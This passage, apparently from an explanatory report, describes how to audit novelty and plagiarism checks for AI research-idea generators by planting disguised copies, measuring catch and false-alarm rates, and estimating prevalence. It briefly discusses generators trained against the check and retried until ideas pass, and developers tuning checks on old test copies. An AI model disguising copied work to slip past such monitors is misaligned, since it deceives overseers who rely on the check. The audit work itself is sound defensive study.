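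An overseer can measure these rates by planting known copies. The auditors choose source papers and have the generator under review rewrite them under normal conditions. Someone confirms that each rewrite still contains the source's main contribution, because otherwise the audit would count a missed copy when the rewrite was no longer a copy. The rewrites then go into the ordinary queue, and the reviewers don't know which items they are.

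For each copy, the auditors record whether the corpus contains the source, where the search ranked it, whether the comparison step recognised it and whether the score passed the threshold. Suppose, of 100 planted copies, five have no source in the corpus, the search misses 25, the comparison step rejects ten, the threshold suppresses four and the check catches 56. The later steps catch 56 of the 70 copies whose source the search finds, or 80%, so a perfect search would add about 20 more. Perfecting the comparison step and threshold would add 14, so money would be more useful here if spent on search than on a better comparison step.

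The audit also needs original papers, which the check should accept. Liu and colleagues reused the disguised papers for this by testing each one again with its source removed from the collection. Si and colleagues' check rejected all 380 disguised papers when the source was present and 359 when it was absent, so its verdict depended on the source in only 21 cases. The AI Scientist's check also rejected all 380 but named the correct source for only 292, even though it could list up to three papers. Both checks would have scored perfectly if Liu and colleagues had counted only rejections with the source present.

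Original ideas from crowded fields are the hardest test, and people should label at least some of them. In Liu and colleagues' audit, language models labelled the original ideas, with a small human check, and the same model wrote and judged the disguises.

The sample must be large enough for the decision that depends on it. If a check catches 90 of 100 planted copies, its true catch rate is probably between 83% and 94%. If it flags none of 100 originals, its false-alarm rate could still be 3%, or 300 wrongly flagged per 10,000 originals. Several rewrites of one paper provide less evidence than the same number of rewrites of different papers. When Liu and colleagues allowed for this, they could no longer statistically distinguish ClaimNov from CoI-Agent.

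Auditors should check the planted copies against the full corpus, since searching a collection of 20 papers is hardly a test. They also need new copies for each audit, because developers may have tuned the check on the old ones. They should repeat the audit whenever the generator, judge or embedding model changes, or the corpus grows substantially.

Nobody seems to have published an audit of this kind for a generator trained against the check. Liu and colleagues ran only a small pilot that sent rejected ideas back to the generator, and measured how often ideas were rejected and what that cost. They left the effect on novelty to future work, because experts would have to judge the ideas that eventually passed. In the meantime, an audit can at least report the catch rate after one, three and ten tries, so that an overseer can use the figure that matches the number of tries the generator gets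 in practice.

Once an audit has produced c and f, the share of all items that the check flags, F, gives an estimate of how many copies there were to begin with:

p = (F − f) / (c − f)

If a check flags 12% of submissions, catches 60% of planted copies and wrongly flags 2% of originals, then about 17% of all submissions are copies, as are about 8% of those with a clean result. The accuracy of these estimates depends on how closely the planted copies resemble the real ones.
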